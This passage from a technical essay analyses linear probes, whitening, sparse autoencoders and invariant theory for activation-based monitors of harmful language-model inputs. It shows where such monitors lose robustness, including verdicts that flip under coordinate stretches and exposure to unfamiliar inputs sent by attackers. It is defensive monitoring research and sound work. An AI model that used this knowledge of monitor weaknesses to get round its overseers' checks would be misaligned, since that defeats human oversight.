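w′ = A⁻ᵀw and b′ = b − w′·t

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. The check is short: w′·(Ah + t) + b′ = wᵀA⁻¹Ah + b = w·h + b. A training procedure is equivariant if it arrives at these weights by itself when it runs on the new data.

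Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, minimizes a loss that depends on the data only through the labels and the scores:

loss = Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))), with yᵢ = 1 for harmful examples and −1 for harmless ones

Every old probe has a counterpart (w′, b′) with the same scores and therefore the same loss, so the old minimum maps to the new one. Without a penalty, logistic regression therefore respects all of Aff(d) if it has a unique minimum. This condition can easily fail for hidden states. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to 4,097 examples in general position, however they are labelled, and the loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, so it has no minimum. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, point out that the fit then converges to the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples. Stretching some directions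 more than others can change which boundary that is, so in this case logistic regression respects only rotations, reflections, shifts and a common rescaling.

Linear discriminant analysis uses the mean difference Δμ, the average harmful hidden state minus the average harmless one, and the within-class covariance Σ, a matrix that records how the examples of each class spread around their own average. Its weights are w = Σ⁻¹Δμ. In the new coordinates Δμ becomes AΔμ and Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, so

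w′ = (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹AΔμ = A⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹A⁻¹AΔμ = A⁻ᵀw

which is the required rule, and a threshold halfway between the class averages takes care of t. The discriminant therefore respects Aff(d) too, if Σ has an inverse. With d = 4,096 that takes at least 4,098 examples.

Developers often add a ridge penalty, λ‖w‖², to the logistic loss to prevent overfitting. When A transforms the activations, the corresponding weights, A⁻ᵀw, fit the data as well as before, but their penalty is λ‖A⁻ᵀw‖², which equals the old one for all w only if A is a rotation or reflection. If we multiply one coordinate by 10, a weight a tenth as large has the same effect and a hundredth of the penalty, so the refitted probe relies more on that coordinate. Shifts don't cause this problem as long as the penalty leaves out b.

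A mean-difference probe doesn't use the covariance. It scores an input by Δμ·(h − m), where m is the midpoint between the class averages. Because m is subtracted, shifting all the activations by the same amount doesn't change the score. A linear map A changes the score to ΔμᵀAᵀA(h − m), which equals the original for all data only if AᵀA = I, so the only linear maps that always preserve the score are again rotations and reflections.

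An L1 penalty, λΣ|wⱼ|, pushes most weights to exactly zero. Only reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs preserves it: the weights (1, 0) cost λ, and after a rotation by 45 degrees they cost 1.41λ. The same goes for a procedure that picks the 50 neurons whose class averages differ most and fits a probe to those. (A fixed list of neuron numbers does not survive even a reordering.)

For sparse autoencoders, basis independence has to be considered separately for inputs and outputs. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. The coefficients, or latents, can then feed a monitor. Yao and colleagues show that, for any affine change of the hidden states, one can adjust the encoder and decoder so that every latent keeps its value. The family of sparse autoencoders is therefore stable under Aff(d).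 Training, however, minimizes the squared length of the reconstruction error, which only rotations, reflections and shifts preserve. Among the latents themselves, the sparsity penalty allows only reordering and sign changes. A monitor on one latent therefore depends less on the basis than a monitor on one coordinate of the residual stream, since retraining the autoencoder after a rotation can in principle recover the same latent under a different index.

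| Detector | Changes its training respects | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no penalty, overlapping classes | Aff(d) | Nothing within Aff(d) |
| Linear discriminant, invertible covariance | Aff(d) | Nothing within Aff(d) |
| Logistic regression, no penalty, separable classes | Rotations, reflections, shifts, one common scale | Distance to the boundary |
| Ridge-penalized logistic regression | Rotations, reflections, shifts | Length of the weights |
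| Centred mean difference | Rotations, reflections, shifts | Dot product of two hidden states |
| Sparse autoencoder, input side | Rotations, reflections, shifts | Length of the reconstruction error |
| L1-penalized logistic regression | Reordering, sign changes, shifts | Sum of absolute weights |
| Probe on selected neurons | Reordering, sign changes, shifts | Choice of individual coordinates |

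These results apply to fits that reach the minimum. A fit that stops early also depends on the optimizer, and with Adam, stopping early can reduce any of these groups to reordering, sign changes and shifts.

An L1-penalized probe on the neurons of a gated MLP can handle their arbitrary order and scale if developers first divide each neuron's activation by its standard deviation. The residual stream allows any rotation, and no equally simple step corrects for this when the same probe is used there.

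### A stretched axis

For example, suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, with harmful examples averaging (0.5, 0.5) and harmless ones averaging (−0.5, −0.5). Within each class, the covariance is the identity matrix, so the examples spread equally in all directions. The midpoint between the means is zero, and Δμ = (1, 1). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the discriminant points along the mean difference when both classes have the same round spread. Both probes therefore have weights (1, 1). The point (1, −2) scores 1 − 2 = −1 on both, so both classify it as harmless.

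If we now stretch the first axis tenfold and refit both probes, the point becomes (10, −2), the class averages become ±(5, 0.5), and the covariance has 100 and 1 on its diagonal.

- The mean-difference probe has weights (10, 1). The score is 10·10 + 1·(−2) = 98, so the verdict flips to harmful.
- The discriminant has weights (10/100, 1/1) = (0.1, 1). The score is 0.1·10 + 1·(−2) = −1, as before.

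The refitted mean-difference probe still points from the harmless average to the harmful one, but in the old coordinates it now computes 100h₁ + h₂, so it almost ignores h₂. If the classes are Gaussian, its AUROC falls from 0.84 to 0.76, while the discriminant's stays at 0.84. The loss in ranking is moderate, but individual verdicts can change completely.

The value vectors inside an attention head allow such stretches, but the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm does not, so a mean-difference monitor is more vulnerable to them when it reads values.

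### Vectors and covectors

The two probes behave differently because a mean difference and a probe's weights are different kinds of object, although a program stores both as lists of d numbers. A mean difference is a vector, the displacement between two points in the space of hidden states, and it becomes AΔμ. A probe's weights form a covector, which we pair with a hidden state to get a number. To keep that number the same, the weights must become A⁻ᵀw. For a rotation, A⁻ᵀ equals A, so the two rules agree. Under the stretch, the vector (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), but the covector (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1).

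In two or more dimensions, the only formula that turns Δμ alone into a probe that transforms correctly under every invertible linear map is the one that always returns zero. To see this in two dimensions, suppose a formula turns the vector (1, 0) into the covector (p, q). Doubling the second coordinate leaves (1, 0) unchanged, so the covector must stay the same too. But this map turns the covector (p, q) into (p, q/2), so q = 0. The shear that sends (x, y) to (x + y, y) also leaves (1, 0) unchanged, and it turns (p, q) into (p, q − p), so p = 0. Since an invertible map can turn (1, 0) into any other nonzero vector, the formula returns zero for all of them. Yao and colleagues prove the corresponding result for turning covectors into vectors.

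The conversion requires an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. We can write it as ⟨v, h⟩ = vᵀMh, where M is a symmetric matrix with ⟨v, v⟩ positive for every nonzero v. The probe made from Δμ then has weights MΔμ. An ordinary mean-difference probe uses M = I both before and after the stretch. To keep the same inner product, M would have to become A⁻ᵀMA⁻¹, which here has 0.01 and 1 on its diagonal, and the score would be 0.01·10·10 + 1·(−2) = −1. The discriminant uses M = Σ⁻¹, which changes in this way because Σ is computed from the stretched data.

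The distinction also matters for steering, which adds a vector to the hidden state to change what the model does. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions between the discriminant and the mean difference in three models, holding the side effect on unrelated text fixed. For truthfulness, the best probe direction shifted the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did, but for sentiment it steered about as well. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was at least as close to the mean difference as the best probe direction was.

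Confusing the two kinds of object can make a method sound more robust than it is. Leask and Al Moubayed rewrite probe directions as weighted sums of as few as 10 hidden states and describe the resulting probes as invariant to affine transformations. If we recompute the same hidden states in new coordinates and keep the weights, the sum transforms correctly as a vector, except that shifting the coordinates also shifts the sum unless the weights add up to zero. But a monitor that took the ordinary dot product of this sum with new inputs would have the same weakness as a mean-difference probe, which is also a weighted sum of hidden states.

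### An inner product from the readout

Because the readout can compensate for any invertible map of the final hidden states, training does not determine an inner product. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) therefore adds the principle that concepts should be orthogonal if they can vary independently. For example, one can change a word from English to French without changing whether it refers to a man or a woman.

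Their construction starts from the rows of the readout, which are covectors. The difference between the rows for "queen" and "king" serves as a covector u for the concept male-to-female. The matching vector v should raise that concept when added to a hidden state and leave every independent concept alone. Let C be the covariance of the readout rows over the whole vocabulary. The argument then takes three steps:

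1. For a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, independent concepts should be uncorrelated. If z is the vector of another such concept, this means vᵀCz = 0, so the covector Cv gives zero on z.
2. Adding z must not change the first concept, so u also gives zero on z.
3. If there are d − 1 such concepts with linearly independent vectors, only one direction of covector gives zero on all of them. So Cv is a multiple of u, and v is a multiple of C⁻¹u.

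This suggests C⁻¹ as the inner product on covectors. To convert in the other direction, from a mean difference to a probe, we would set w = CΔμ. In new coordinates C becomes A⁻ᵀCA⁻¹, so w becomes A⁻ᵀw, and the probe respects all of Aff(d). Unlike the discriminant, it takes its covariance from the readout rather than from labelled examples. Park and colleagues tested the conversion from covectors to vectors. In Llama 2 7B, adding the male-to-female vector to the final hidden state for "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word. It also raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king".

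Orthogonality still leaves d numbers free, one scale per concept, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 because they had no reason to choose other values. Their theory covers only the final hidden state, but many monitors read middle layers. It also defines concepts by pairs of single tokens, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs. A developer could still apply C to a mean difference for truthfulness, but the argument that justified C would not cover that use.

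Park and colleagues also found that most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal under their inner product, and *When Language Representations Interact* reports largely separable directions for 28 pairs of languages under the same kind of inner product. This evidence is weaker than it looks. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue that such results are trivial in high dimensions. When they applied the same transformation to a later version of the method, joy and sadness were nearly orthogonal even though they are opposites. So were categories of random objects, and so were concepts in an untrained readout. This criticism does not affect the steering result, which does not depend on orthogonality, or the algebra, because C transforms correctly when the coordinates change whether or not it captures meaning.

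### The cost of whitening

The discriminant is the same as a mean-difference probe on whitened data. Whitening multiplies every hidden state by Σ^(−1/2), which gives all directions equal variance within the classes. The dot product of the whitened Δμ and the whitened h is then ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹h. The main objection to whitening is that it gives meaningless directions as much weight as meaningful ones.

Suppose there are 50 harmful and 50 harmless examples, and one coordinate has variance v and is unrelated to harm. By chance, its class averages will differ by about √(2v/50) = 0.2√v. A mean-difference probe uses this difference as the coordinate's weight, so the coordinate adds noise of about 0.2√v·√v = 0.2v to the score, which is negligible when v is small. The discriminant divides the weight by v, so the noise becomes about 0.2 regardless of v. Together, 4000 such coordinates add noise of about 0.2·√4000,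 or 12.6, while the average scores of the two classes differ by only 2 in the example with the stretched axis. This calculation also assumes that Σ is known exactly, but 100 examples are too few to determine it.

Wadia and Duckworth (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, prove that models with a fully connected first layer can generalize only from the matrix of dot products between pairs of examples, and that whitening removes information from this matrix. If there are no more examples than coordinates, full whitening can make all the examples orthogonal and equally long, which leaves nothing in the matrix to learn from. Because whitening amplifies weak directions, it can also hurt a monitor that developers transfer to another model.

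Whitening also assumes that the monitor's future inputs will vary in the same way as the training examples. Marks and Tegmark apply the covariance correction to their truth probes only when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, and use the plain mean difference otherwise. This matters for safety monitors because attackers have an incentive to send unfamiliar inputs.

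Ignoring the covariance is costly too, so a compromise is attractive. Sadeghi and Becker use the weights

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

up to scale, where a large λ gives the mean difference and a small one moves towards the discriminant. They measure λ in units of τ, the average variance per coordinate, because τ is about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. Detection of truthfulness and sentiment was best with λ near τ, where the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98. The plain mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89.

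With the added term λI, the verdict is no longer invariant under all of Aff(d). When λ = τ, the point in the stretched-axis example scores −0.5 before the stretch and about 0.63 afterwards, so the verdict flips here too. But because λ scales with the data, the verdict is still invariant under rotations, reflections, shifts and a common rescaling. Those include every change of coordinates that the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm is known to allow in general.

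## Which polynomial invariants exist for hidden states

The invariant scores in the examples so far were lengths and distances. Whether others exist depends on the group. For polynomials, which are sums of products of coordinates, invariant theory answers this question for each of the main groups with a list of basic invariants from which all the others can be built.

### Generators and separating sets

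Permutations are the easiest case. Suppose that two neurons in an MLP hold the values x and y and that their numbering is arbitrary. The polynomials x + y, xy, x² + y² and x²y + xy² all keep their values when x and y swap places. Adding or multiplying two invariant polynomials gives another one, so the invariant polynomials form a ring, a collection closed under addition, subtraction and multiplication. The ring is infinite, but x + y and xy are enough to build all of it. For example,

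x² + y² = (x + y)² − 2xy

x²y + xy² = xy(x + y)

Polynomials from which one can build the whole ring in this way are its generators.

For n neurons, one set of generators is the power sums

p_k = x₁ᵏ + x₂ᵏ + … + x_nᵏ, for k = 1, 2, …, n

*Degree Bounds for Separating Polynomial and Neural Invariants for Point Clouds* (Hordan, Derksen and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the power sums also determine the n values, except for their order. For example, if two neurons have values x and y with x + y = 4 and x² + y² = 10, then xy = (4² − 10)/2 = 3, so x and y are the roots of t² − 4t + 3, which are 1 and 3.

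David Hilbert proved in 1890 that finite lists of generators exist for many groups besides permutations. In modern terms, the list is finite if the group is reductive (Westrich, 2011, *Polynomial Invariant Theory of the Classical Groups*). Permutations, O(d) and GL(d) all meet this technical condition. Aff(d) fails it because of the shifts, but we can handle those separately by subtracting a reference point from every hidden state.

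The quarter turns of the toy network have three generators. Write the point (x, y) as the complex number x + iy. A quarter turn multiplies this number by i, and i⁴ = 1, so (x + iy)⁴ stays the same. Its real and imaginary parts, together with the squared length, generate the ring:

x² + y², x⁴ − 6x²y² + y⁴, 4x³y − 4xy³

The three invariants equal 10, 28 and 96 at (3, 1) and at the other three points of its orbit. The point (√10, 0) has the same length as (3, 1), but the other two invariants equal 100 and 0 there, so no number of quarter turns takes one point to the other.

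The two polynomials of degree 4 form a separating set, meaning that they distinguish any two orbits, even without the length, because the fourth power of a complex number determines the number up to quarter turns. They do not generate the ring, since a polynomial in them has only terms of degree 0, 4, 8 and so on, and x² + y² has degree 2.

For a monitor, a separating set is usually enough. *If you can distinguish, you can express* (Blum-Smith, Brugman et al., 2025) traces this to the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which says that if a set of continuous functions distinguishes all points of a closed and bounded region, polynomials in those functions can approximate every continuous function on it. The same holds for orbits when the group is compact, as the permutation group and O(d) are. A developer can therefore compute a separating set and feed it to any sufficiently flexible classifier, which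 can approximate any continuous invariant score. For these groups, using only polynomial invariants loses very little.

Separating sets can also be much smaller than generating sets. In one of Blum-Smith and colleagues' examples, the group multiplies two complex numbers by the same nth root of unity. The invariant ring needs n + 1 generators, but three of them separate the orbits, whatever n is. For any compact group, 2D + 1 separating functions are enough, where D is the dimension of the space of orbits, but the proof builds them from a larger separating set, which must already be known.

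Aslan, Platt and Sheard (2022), in *Group invariant machine learning by fundamental domain projections*, consider polynomial invariants impractical for all but very simple group actions, and for permutations they sort the values instead. With 10,000 neurons, the power sums go up to degree 10,000, and an activation of 2 raised to that power is about 10³⁰¹⁰, too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. Sorting distinguishes the same orbits without computing powers.

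### A single hidden state

Under O(d), we can rotate any hidden state onto any other of the same length, so an invariant function f can depend only on length. If f is a polynomial, we can find its form by rotating h onto the first axis:

f(h) = f(‖h‖, 0, …, 0)

The right-hand side is a polynomial in ‖h‖. Reflecting the first axis changes the sign of the first entry but not the polynomial's value, so only even powers can appear. The ring therefore has a single generator, ‖h‖² = h·h.

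Under GL(d), even the length of a hidden state is not invariant. For any two nonzero vectors, some invertible linear map takes one to the other, so all nonzero hidden states form one orbit and an invariant function has the same value on all of them. An invariant polynomial must also have that value at zero because it is continuous, so the only invariant polynomials are constants.

A rotation-invariant monitor that reads only one hidden state can use only that state's length. After RMSNorm, all hidden states have the same length, so the monitor's score is the same for every input. Before RMSNorm, the lengths differ, but their common scale is arbitrary, so a threshold on length would have to be set using other hidden states from the same model.

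### Several hidden states and the inner products between them

A monitor can use many more invariants if it can compare the input with anchors. The inner products of all pairs of vectors, including each vector with itself, then generate the invariant polynomials, by Hermann Weyl's first fundamental theorem for O(d).

We apply the same quarter turn as before to the hidden state h = (3, 1) and the anchors a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 2).

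| | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| h | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| a₁ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| a₂ | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) |
| h·h | 10 | 10 |
| h·a₁ | 3 | 3 |
| h·a₂ | 2 | 2 |
| a₁·a₂ | 0 | 0 |

Although every coordinate has changed, every inner product is the same because the anchors rotated with h. If the operator had kept the old anchors, their inner products with the new h would have been −1 and 6 instead of 3 and 2.

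Why is there nothing else to find? Hordan and colleagues give a short argument. Suppose that the vectors x₁, …, x_n have the same inner products as y₁, …, y_n. Then for any weights c₁, …, c_n,

‖Σ cᵢyᵢ‖² = Σ cᵢcⱼ(yᵢ·yⱼ) = Σ cᵢcⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ) = ‖Σ cᵢxᵢ‖²

The rule that sends each Σ cᵢxᵢ to Σ cᵢyᵢ therefore preserves length and extends to a rotation or reflection of the whole space. The two sets of vectors lie in the same orbit, so any invariant function, polynomial or not, has the same value on both. Weyl's theorem is stronger in one respect, since it guarantees that an invariant polynomial is a polynomial in the inner products, not just some function of them.

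Distances and angles can be computed from inner products. For example, the squared distance from h to a₁ is h·h − 2h·a₁ + a₁·a₁ = 10 − 6 + 1 = 5. Detectors that compare an input with anchors by angle or distance therefore use only inner products. If the group also contains shifts, we first subtract one anchor from all the other vectors, then take inner products of the differences.

If the group contained rotations but no reflections, the determinant of any d of the vectors would also be invariant, as Blum-Smith and Villar note. In the example, the determinant of a₁ and h is 1·1 − 0·3 = 1. A reflection changes its sign, and RMSNorm commutes with reflections, so a monitor on the residual stream can't rely on that sign. A determinant in 4,096 dimensions also requires 4,096 vectors.

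With m anchors, the monitor computes m + 1 numbers for each input: the inner product of h with each anchor, and the squared length of h. The inner products among the anchors are constants of the model. Liu and Kileel (2026), in *Equivariant Modeling with Polynomial Features via Minimal Homogeneous Generators*, confirm that the inner products are a minimal set of generators at any width, so none of them is redundant. A monitor with 100 anchors therefore computes 101 numbers whether d is 2 or 4,096.

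### Any invertible map and the logits

If the group is GL(d), adding more hidden states does not produce any polynomial invariants. Multiplying all of them by a positive number t is an invertible map, so an invariant polynomial p has to satisfy

p(th₁, …, th_m) = p(h₁, …, h_m) for every t > 0

As t shrinks towards zero, the left-hand side approaches p(0, …, 0). The right-hand side does not depend on t, so p is the constant p(0, …, 0). Blum-Smith and colleagues explain that, in general, no invariant polynomial can distinguish two orbits that both come arbitrarily close to the same point. Here, every orbit comes arbitrarily close to the origin.

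Covectors such as readout rows scale the opposite way, so pairing them with hidden states can produce invariants. Procesi (2020), in *Tensor fundamental theorems of invariant theory*, states the first fundamental theorem for this group. For vectors h₁, …, h_m and covectors u₁, …, u_k, the m·k pairings uᵢ·hⱼ generate all the invariant polynomials.

In one dimension, the proof takes a few lines. Hidden states and readout rows are then single numbers, and a change of coordinates multiplies every h by some g and divides every u by g. A product of r hidden states and s readout entries changes by a factor of g^(r−s). Terms with different powers of g cannot cancel for every g, so each term of an invariant polynomial must have r = s. We can then pair off the factors, as in

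h₁h₂u₁u₂ = (u₁h₁)(u₂h₂)

A logit is the pairing of a final hidden state with a readout row. So if a score is a polynomial in the final hidden states and the readout rows, and no invertible map changes it, then it is a polynomial in the logits. Anyone who has the logits can compute the score without looking inside the model.

Procesi's second fundamental theorem describes the relations among these pairings. The table of logits has rank at most d, so every square block with d + 1 rows and d + 1 columns has determinant zero, and all the relations follow from this. With d or fewer inputs there are no such blocks, and the logits satisfy no polynomial relations.

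At the last layer, the restriction to logits loses no information if the readout matrix U has rank d, because the logits then determine the hidden state. Any linear probe w is then a weighted sum of readout rows, so its score is the same weighted sum of logits. In the toy network, one readout row was (2, 1). Suppose that another is (0, 1). The logits of h = (3, 1) are then 7 and 1. The probe (1, 0) is half the first row minus half the second, so its score is ½·7 − ½·1 = 3, the same as before. Computed this way, the score is invariant under GL(d). An observer who has only the generated text has much less information than one who has all the logits.

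This equivalence does not extend to middle layers, where a hidden state can contain information that has not reached the logits at that token. To use this information, a fully invariant monitor needs other reference objects that transform with the coordinates. The rows of the next layer's reading matrices would work, since they are covectors too, and their pairings with the normalized hidden state are the inputs to that layer's heads and neurons. Stored hidden states could also serve, but the monitor would have to combine them with a non-polynomial function.

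### Division and the Mahalanobis distance

In the anchor example, h = 3a₁ + ½a₂. The coefficients 3 and ½ are the same in all coordinates that an invertible map can produce, because applying A to both sides gives Ah = 3Aa₁ + ½Aa₂. They are invariants of three hidden states, which seems to contradict the result that only constants are invariant. But the coefficients are not polynomials. By Cramer's rule, the first is a ratio of determinants:

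det(h, a₂) / det(a₁, a₂) = 6/2 = 3

An invertible map A multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by det A, which cancels. Both also shrink together as the vectors shrink towards zero, so their ratio does not change. Rosenlicht's theorem, which Blum-Smith and colleagues discuss, guarantees that rational invariants (ratios of polynomials) can separate almost all orbits over the complex numbers for a very general class of groups.

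These invariants need many anchors. An invertible map can take any set of d linearly independent vectors to any other such set, so nothing about d or fewer such vectors is invariant. With d = 4,096, the monitor needs 4,096 anchors before h has any invariant relation to them, or 4,097 if shifts are also allowed.

The best-known invariant of this kind is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual h is compared with a set of reference examples. If μ is the mean of their hidden states and Σ is their covariance, the squared distance is

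D²(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Under the affine change h′ = Ah + t, the mean becomes Aμ + t and the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ. The shift cancels in the difference, and

(h − μ)ᵀAᵀ (A⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹A⁻¹) A(h − μ) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

so the distance stays the same. Dividing by det Σ, which is part of inverting Σ, makes this a rational function rather than a polynomial.

For example, let h = (3, 1) and μ = (1, 0), and let Σ be diagonal with entries 4 and 1. Then D² = 2²/4 + 1²/1 = 2. Stretching the first axis tenfold and then shifting everything by (5, 5) changes the hidden state to (35, 6), the mean to (15, 5) and the diagonal entries of the covariance to 400 and 1. D² is still 20²/400 + 1²/1 = 2, but the ordinary squared distance rises from 5 to 401.

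The formula requires Σ to have an inverse, which takes at least d + 1 reference examples. With only d + 1, Σ cannot show which of them are unusual, because they all have the same Mahalanobis distance from the mean. In two dimensions, for example, three examples form a triangle, and an affine map can turn any triangle into an equilateral one. Σ needs more examples to hold any information that such a map cannot remove.

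### From invariant scores to probe directions

Besides scores, a developer may want to know which formulas can produce a probe direction that transforms correctly when the coordinates change. Because a direction is a vector, these formulas must be equivariant rather than invariant. Blum-Smith and Villar explain how to derive equivariant maps from a list of invariants, using a procedure they attribute to the mathematician Bernard Malgrange.

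Suppose that a training procedure takes hidden states v₁, …, v_n and returns a direction w = f(v₁, …, v_n). Let f be a polynomial that is equivariant under O(d), so that rotating all the v's rotates w in the same way. The derivation has four steps:

1. Introduce an extra vector ℓ and form the number f(v₁, …, v_n)·ℓ. If we rotate the v's and ℓ together, f rotates with them, so this number is invariant.
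2. By Weyl's theorem, it is a polynomial in the inner products vᵢ·vⱼ, vᵢ·ℓ and ℓ·ℓ.
3. The number is linear in ℓ: doubling ℓ doubles it. Each term therefore has exactly one factor of the form vᵢ·ℓ and no factor ℓ·ℓ, which would make it quadratic.
4. Collecting the terms gives f·ℓ = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ·ℓ), where each pᵢ is a polynomial in the inner products of the v's. This holds for every ℓ, so we can remove ℓ from both sides.

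The result is

w = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + p_nv_n

Every such direction is a weighted sum of the training examples, with weights that depend only on the examples' inner products and fixed labels. In the mean-difference probe, the weights are constant. Each harmful example has weight 1/(number of harmful examples), and each harmless example has weight −1/(number of harmless examples).

We can check a more complicated formula on the two anchors. Let w = (a₂·a₂)a₁ + (a₁·a₁)a₂. Before the quarter turn, w = 4(1, 0) + 1(0, 2) = (4, 2), and the score of h = (3, 1) is 4·3 + 2·1 = 14. Afterwards, w = 4(0, 1) + 1(−2, 0) = (−2, 4), which is the old w turned by 90 degrees. The turn also takes h to (−1, 3), so the score is still (−2)(−1) + 4·3 = 14.

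The score of a new input is w·h = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ·h), so a linear probe trained in this way depends on the input only through its inner products with the training examples. These examples serve as anchors, even if the operator stores only w. Refitting a rotation-equivariant linear probe and recomputing an invariant score from anchors are therefore two ways to do the same calculation.

The procedure also extends the earlier result that, under GL(d), a single nonzero mean difference cannot determine a probe that transforms correctly. No nonzero polynomial formula can give such a probe, however many training examples it uses. A probe is a covector under this group, so in step 1 we pair it with an extra hidden state ℓ. The resulting number is an invariant polynomial of hidden states alone, so it must be constant. It is also linear in ℓ, so it is zero for every ℓ, which means the probe itself is zero.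 Linear discriminant analysis avoids this restriction because it inverts the covariance, which involves division.

Blum-Smith and Villar point out that the weights pᵢ need not be polynomials in practice. A neural network can learn them from the inner products instead. Liu and Kileel have written software for the general version of this method and tested it on physical systems. One test was to predict the motion of five charged particles. They took a standard equivariant network, in which one term used a single vector for each pair of particles, and gave that term three vectors and their six inner products. Their smallest model had 4,706 parameters and a mean squared error of 0.00515, compared with 134,020 parameters and an error of 0.00646 for the best standard network they trained. More recent architectures did better than both.

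Another of Liu and Kileel's tests, more relevant to safety, was to predict the electronic structure of a water molecule from its shape. When they fitted the model to the 80% of shapes closest to the average, its error was 1.26 units on new shapes from that region and 78.80 on shapes outside it. The model respects rotations exactly in both regions, so exact symmetry is no reason to expect good scores on inputs that differ from the training data in other ways.

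### Degree bounds at widths in the thousands

A finite list of generators can still be too long to compute. Liu and Kileel's software can find generators for many groups, but their general bound on the storage and computation needed for one polynomial of degree D is of order (D + 2)²ⁿ, where n is the number of input coordinates. For a single hidden state with 4,096 coordinates and D = 2, that is 4⁸¹⁹², or about 10⁴⁹³². Liu and Kileel describe the bound as very rough and use it to show that these requirements grow only polynomially with D when n is fixed. It gives no reason to expect that a general search could run at the width of a language model. For hidden states under O(d), Weyl's theorem makes the search unnecessary because all the generators have degree 2.

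The degree can be much higher if the monitor also has to ignore the order of the hidden states. Hordan and colleagues studied sets of n unordered points, up to rotations and reflections, and proved that a separating set of polynomials must include one of degree at least n²/4 − 1, which is 2,499 for 100 hidden states. Their proof uses two regular polygons with the same centre, which for n = 100 have 51 and 49 corners. Rotating one polygon relative to the other usually changes the shape of the combined set, but every invariant polynomial of degree below 2,499 keeps the same value.

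They also proved that the required degree has an upper bound of order dn², where n is the number of hidden states and d is their width. Increasing d beyond n does not raise the required degree, because n vectors span at most n dimensions. For 100 unordered hidden states with 4,096 coordinates, the required degree is therefore between 2,499 and about 5 million.

I would expect a practical monitor to avoid this problem, and the rules of language make that easy.

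The tokens of a text come in a fixed order, so a monitor can compare them position by position, and inner products, which have degree 2, are enough. The lower bound also applies to the worst case, and typical data can be far easier to separate. Blum-Smith and colleagues give the example of cyclic shifts of a list of n numbers, where separating all orbits takes polynomials up to degree n, but degree 3 is enough for almost all of them.

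A linear map M from the residual stream to itself, such as the product W_O W_V in an attention head, becomes GMG⁻¹ under a change of coordinates G. Procesi shows that every polynomial invariant of a set of such matrices is a polynomial in the traces (sums of diagonal entries) of their products, such as tr(M₁), tr(M₁M₂) and tr(M₁M₂M₁). For a single d×d matrix, the traces of its first d powers are enough. These traces are the power sums of the matrix's eigenvalues, so a detector can compute the eigenvalues instead.

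With several matrices, the products may need to be extremely long. Yuri Razmyslov proved in 1974 that products of at most d² matrices are enough. *Improving Razmyslov's (1974) bound* (Goel, 2026) lowered this to d² − 2 for d ≥ 3, with a proof checked by the Lean proof assistant. This is the first improvement for general d in about fifty years, but at a width of 4,096 it only reduces the limit from 16,777,216 factors to 16,777,214.

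The lower bound matters more in practice. Goel cites a 1975 result by Kuzmin which implies that, given enough matrices, a generating set must include products of at least d(d + 1)/2 factors. This is 8,390,656 factors for d = 4,096, and 8,256 for the 128 coordinates of one attention head. No monitor could compute a complete set of generators at these sizes. A separating set may need only much shorter products, since these bounds apply only to generating the whole ring.

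## What an invariant detector cannot express

An invariant detector gives every point in an orbit the same score, so it can reproduce a label, such as harmful or harmless, only if the label is constant on each orbit. Because this limit follows from the definition of invariance, a larger classifier or more training data cannot remove it.

For example, suppose that in one fixed model, harmful inputs produce (3, 1) and harmless inputs produce (−1, 3), which is (3, 1) after a quarter turn. The ordinary probe (1, 0) separates them perfectly, with scores of 3 and −1. A detector that is invariant under quarter turns must give them equal scores, so its AUROC is 0.5. The point (−1, 3) could come from a harmless input in the original coordinates or from a harmful input after a quarter turn, and a detector that receives only these two numbers cannot be right in both cases.

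### The lowest possible error

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) calculates the lowest error rate that an invariant classifier can reach. The classifier does best by giving each orbit its most common label, which misclassifies every input on that orbit with a different label. The minimum error is the total share of these inputs across all orbits. If 30% of inputs are harmful and produce (3, 1), and the other 70% are harmless and produce (−1, 3) on the same orbit, the minimum is 30%, which the detector reaches by never raising an alarm.

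Wang and colleagues tested this on printed digits, using a network invariant under quarter turns and reflections of the image. Half a turn makes a 6 look like a 9, so the theory predicts an accuracy of at most 90%. The network reached 92.5%, probably because a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts. An ordinary network reached 96.6%.

Karim and Chlon (2026), in *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written*, give a related bound for robot commands that can be written as either target positions or changes from the current position. A predictor that must give the same answer for both versions can do no better than the best predictor that uses only the less informative version. They also argue that invariance does not worsen the best possible performance if each version can be reconstructed from the other. This needs a further assumption, because one input in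 the first version might look the same as a different input in the second. For example, suppose harmful inputs have positive values, harmless inputs have negative values, and the second version flips every sign. Each version determines the other, but an invariant predictor can use only the absolute value, which may contain no information about harm.

### Averaging over rotations

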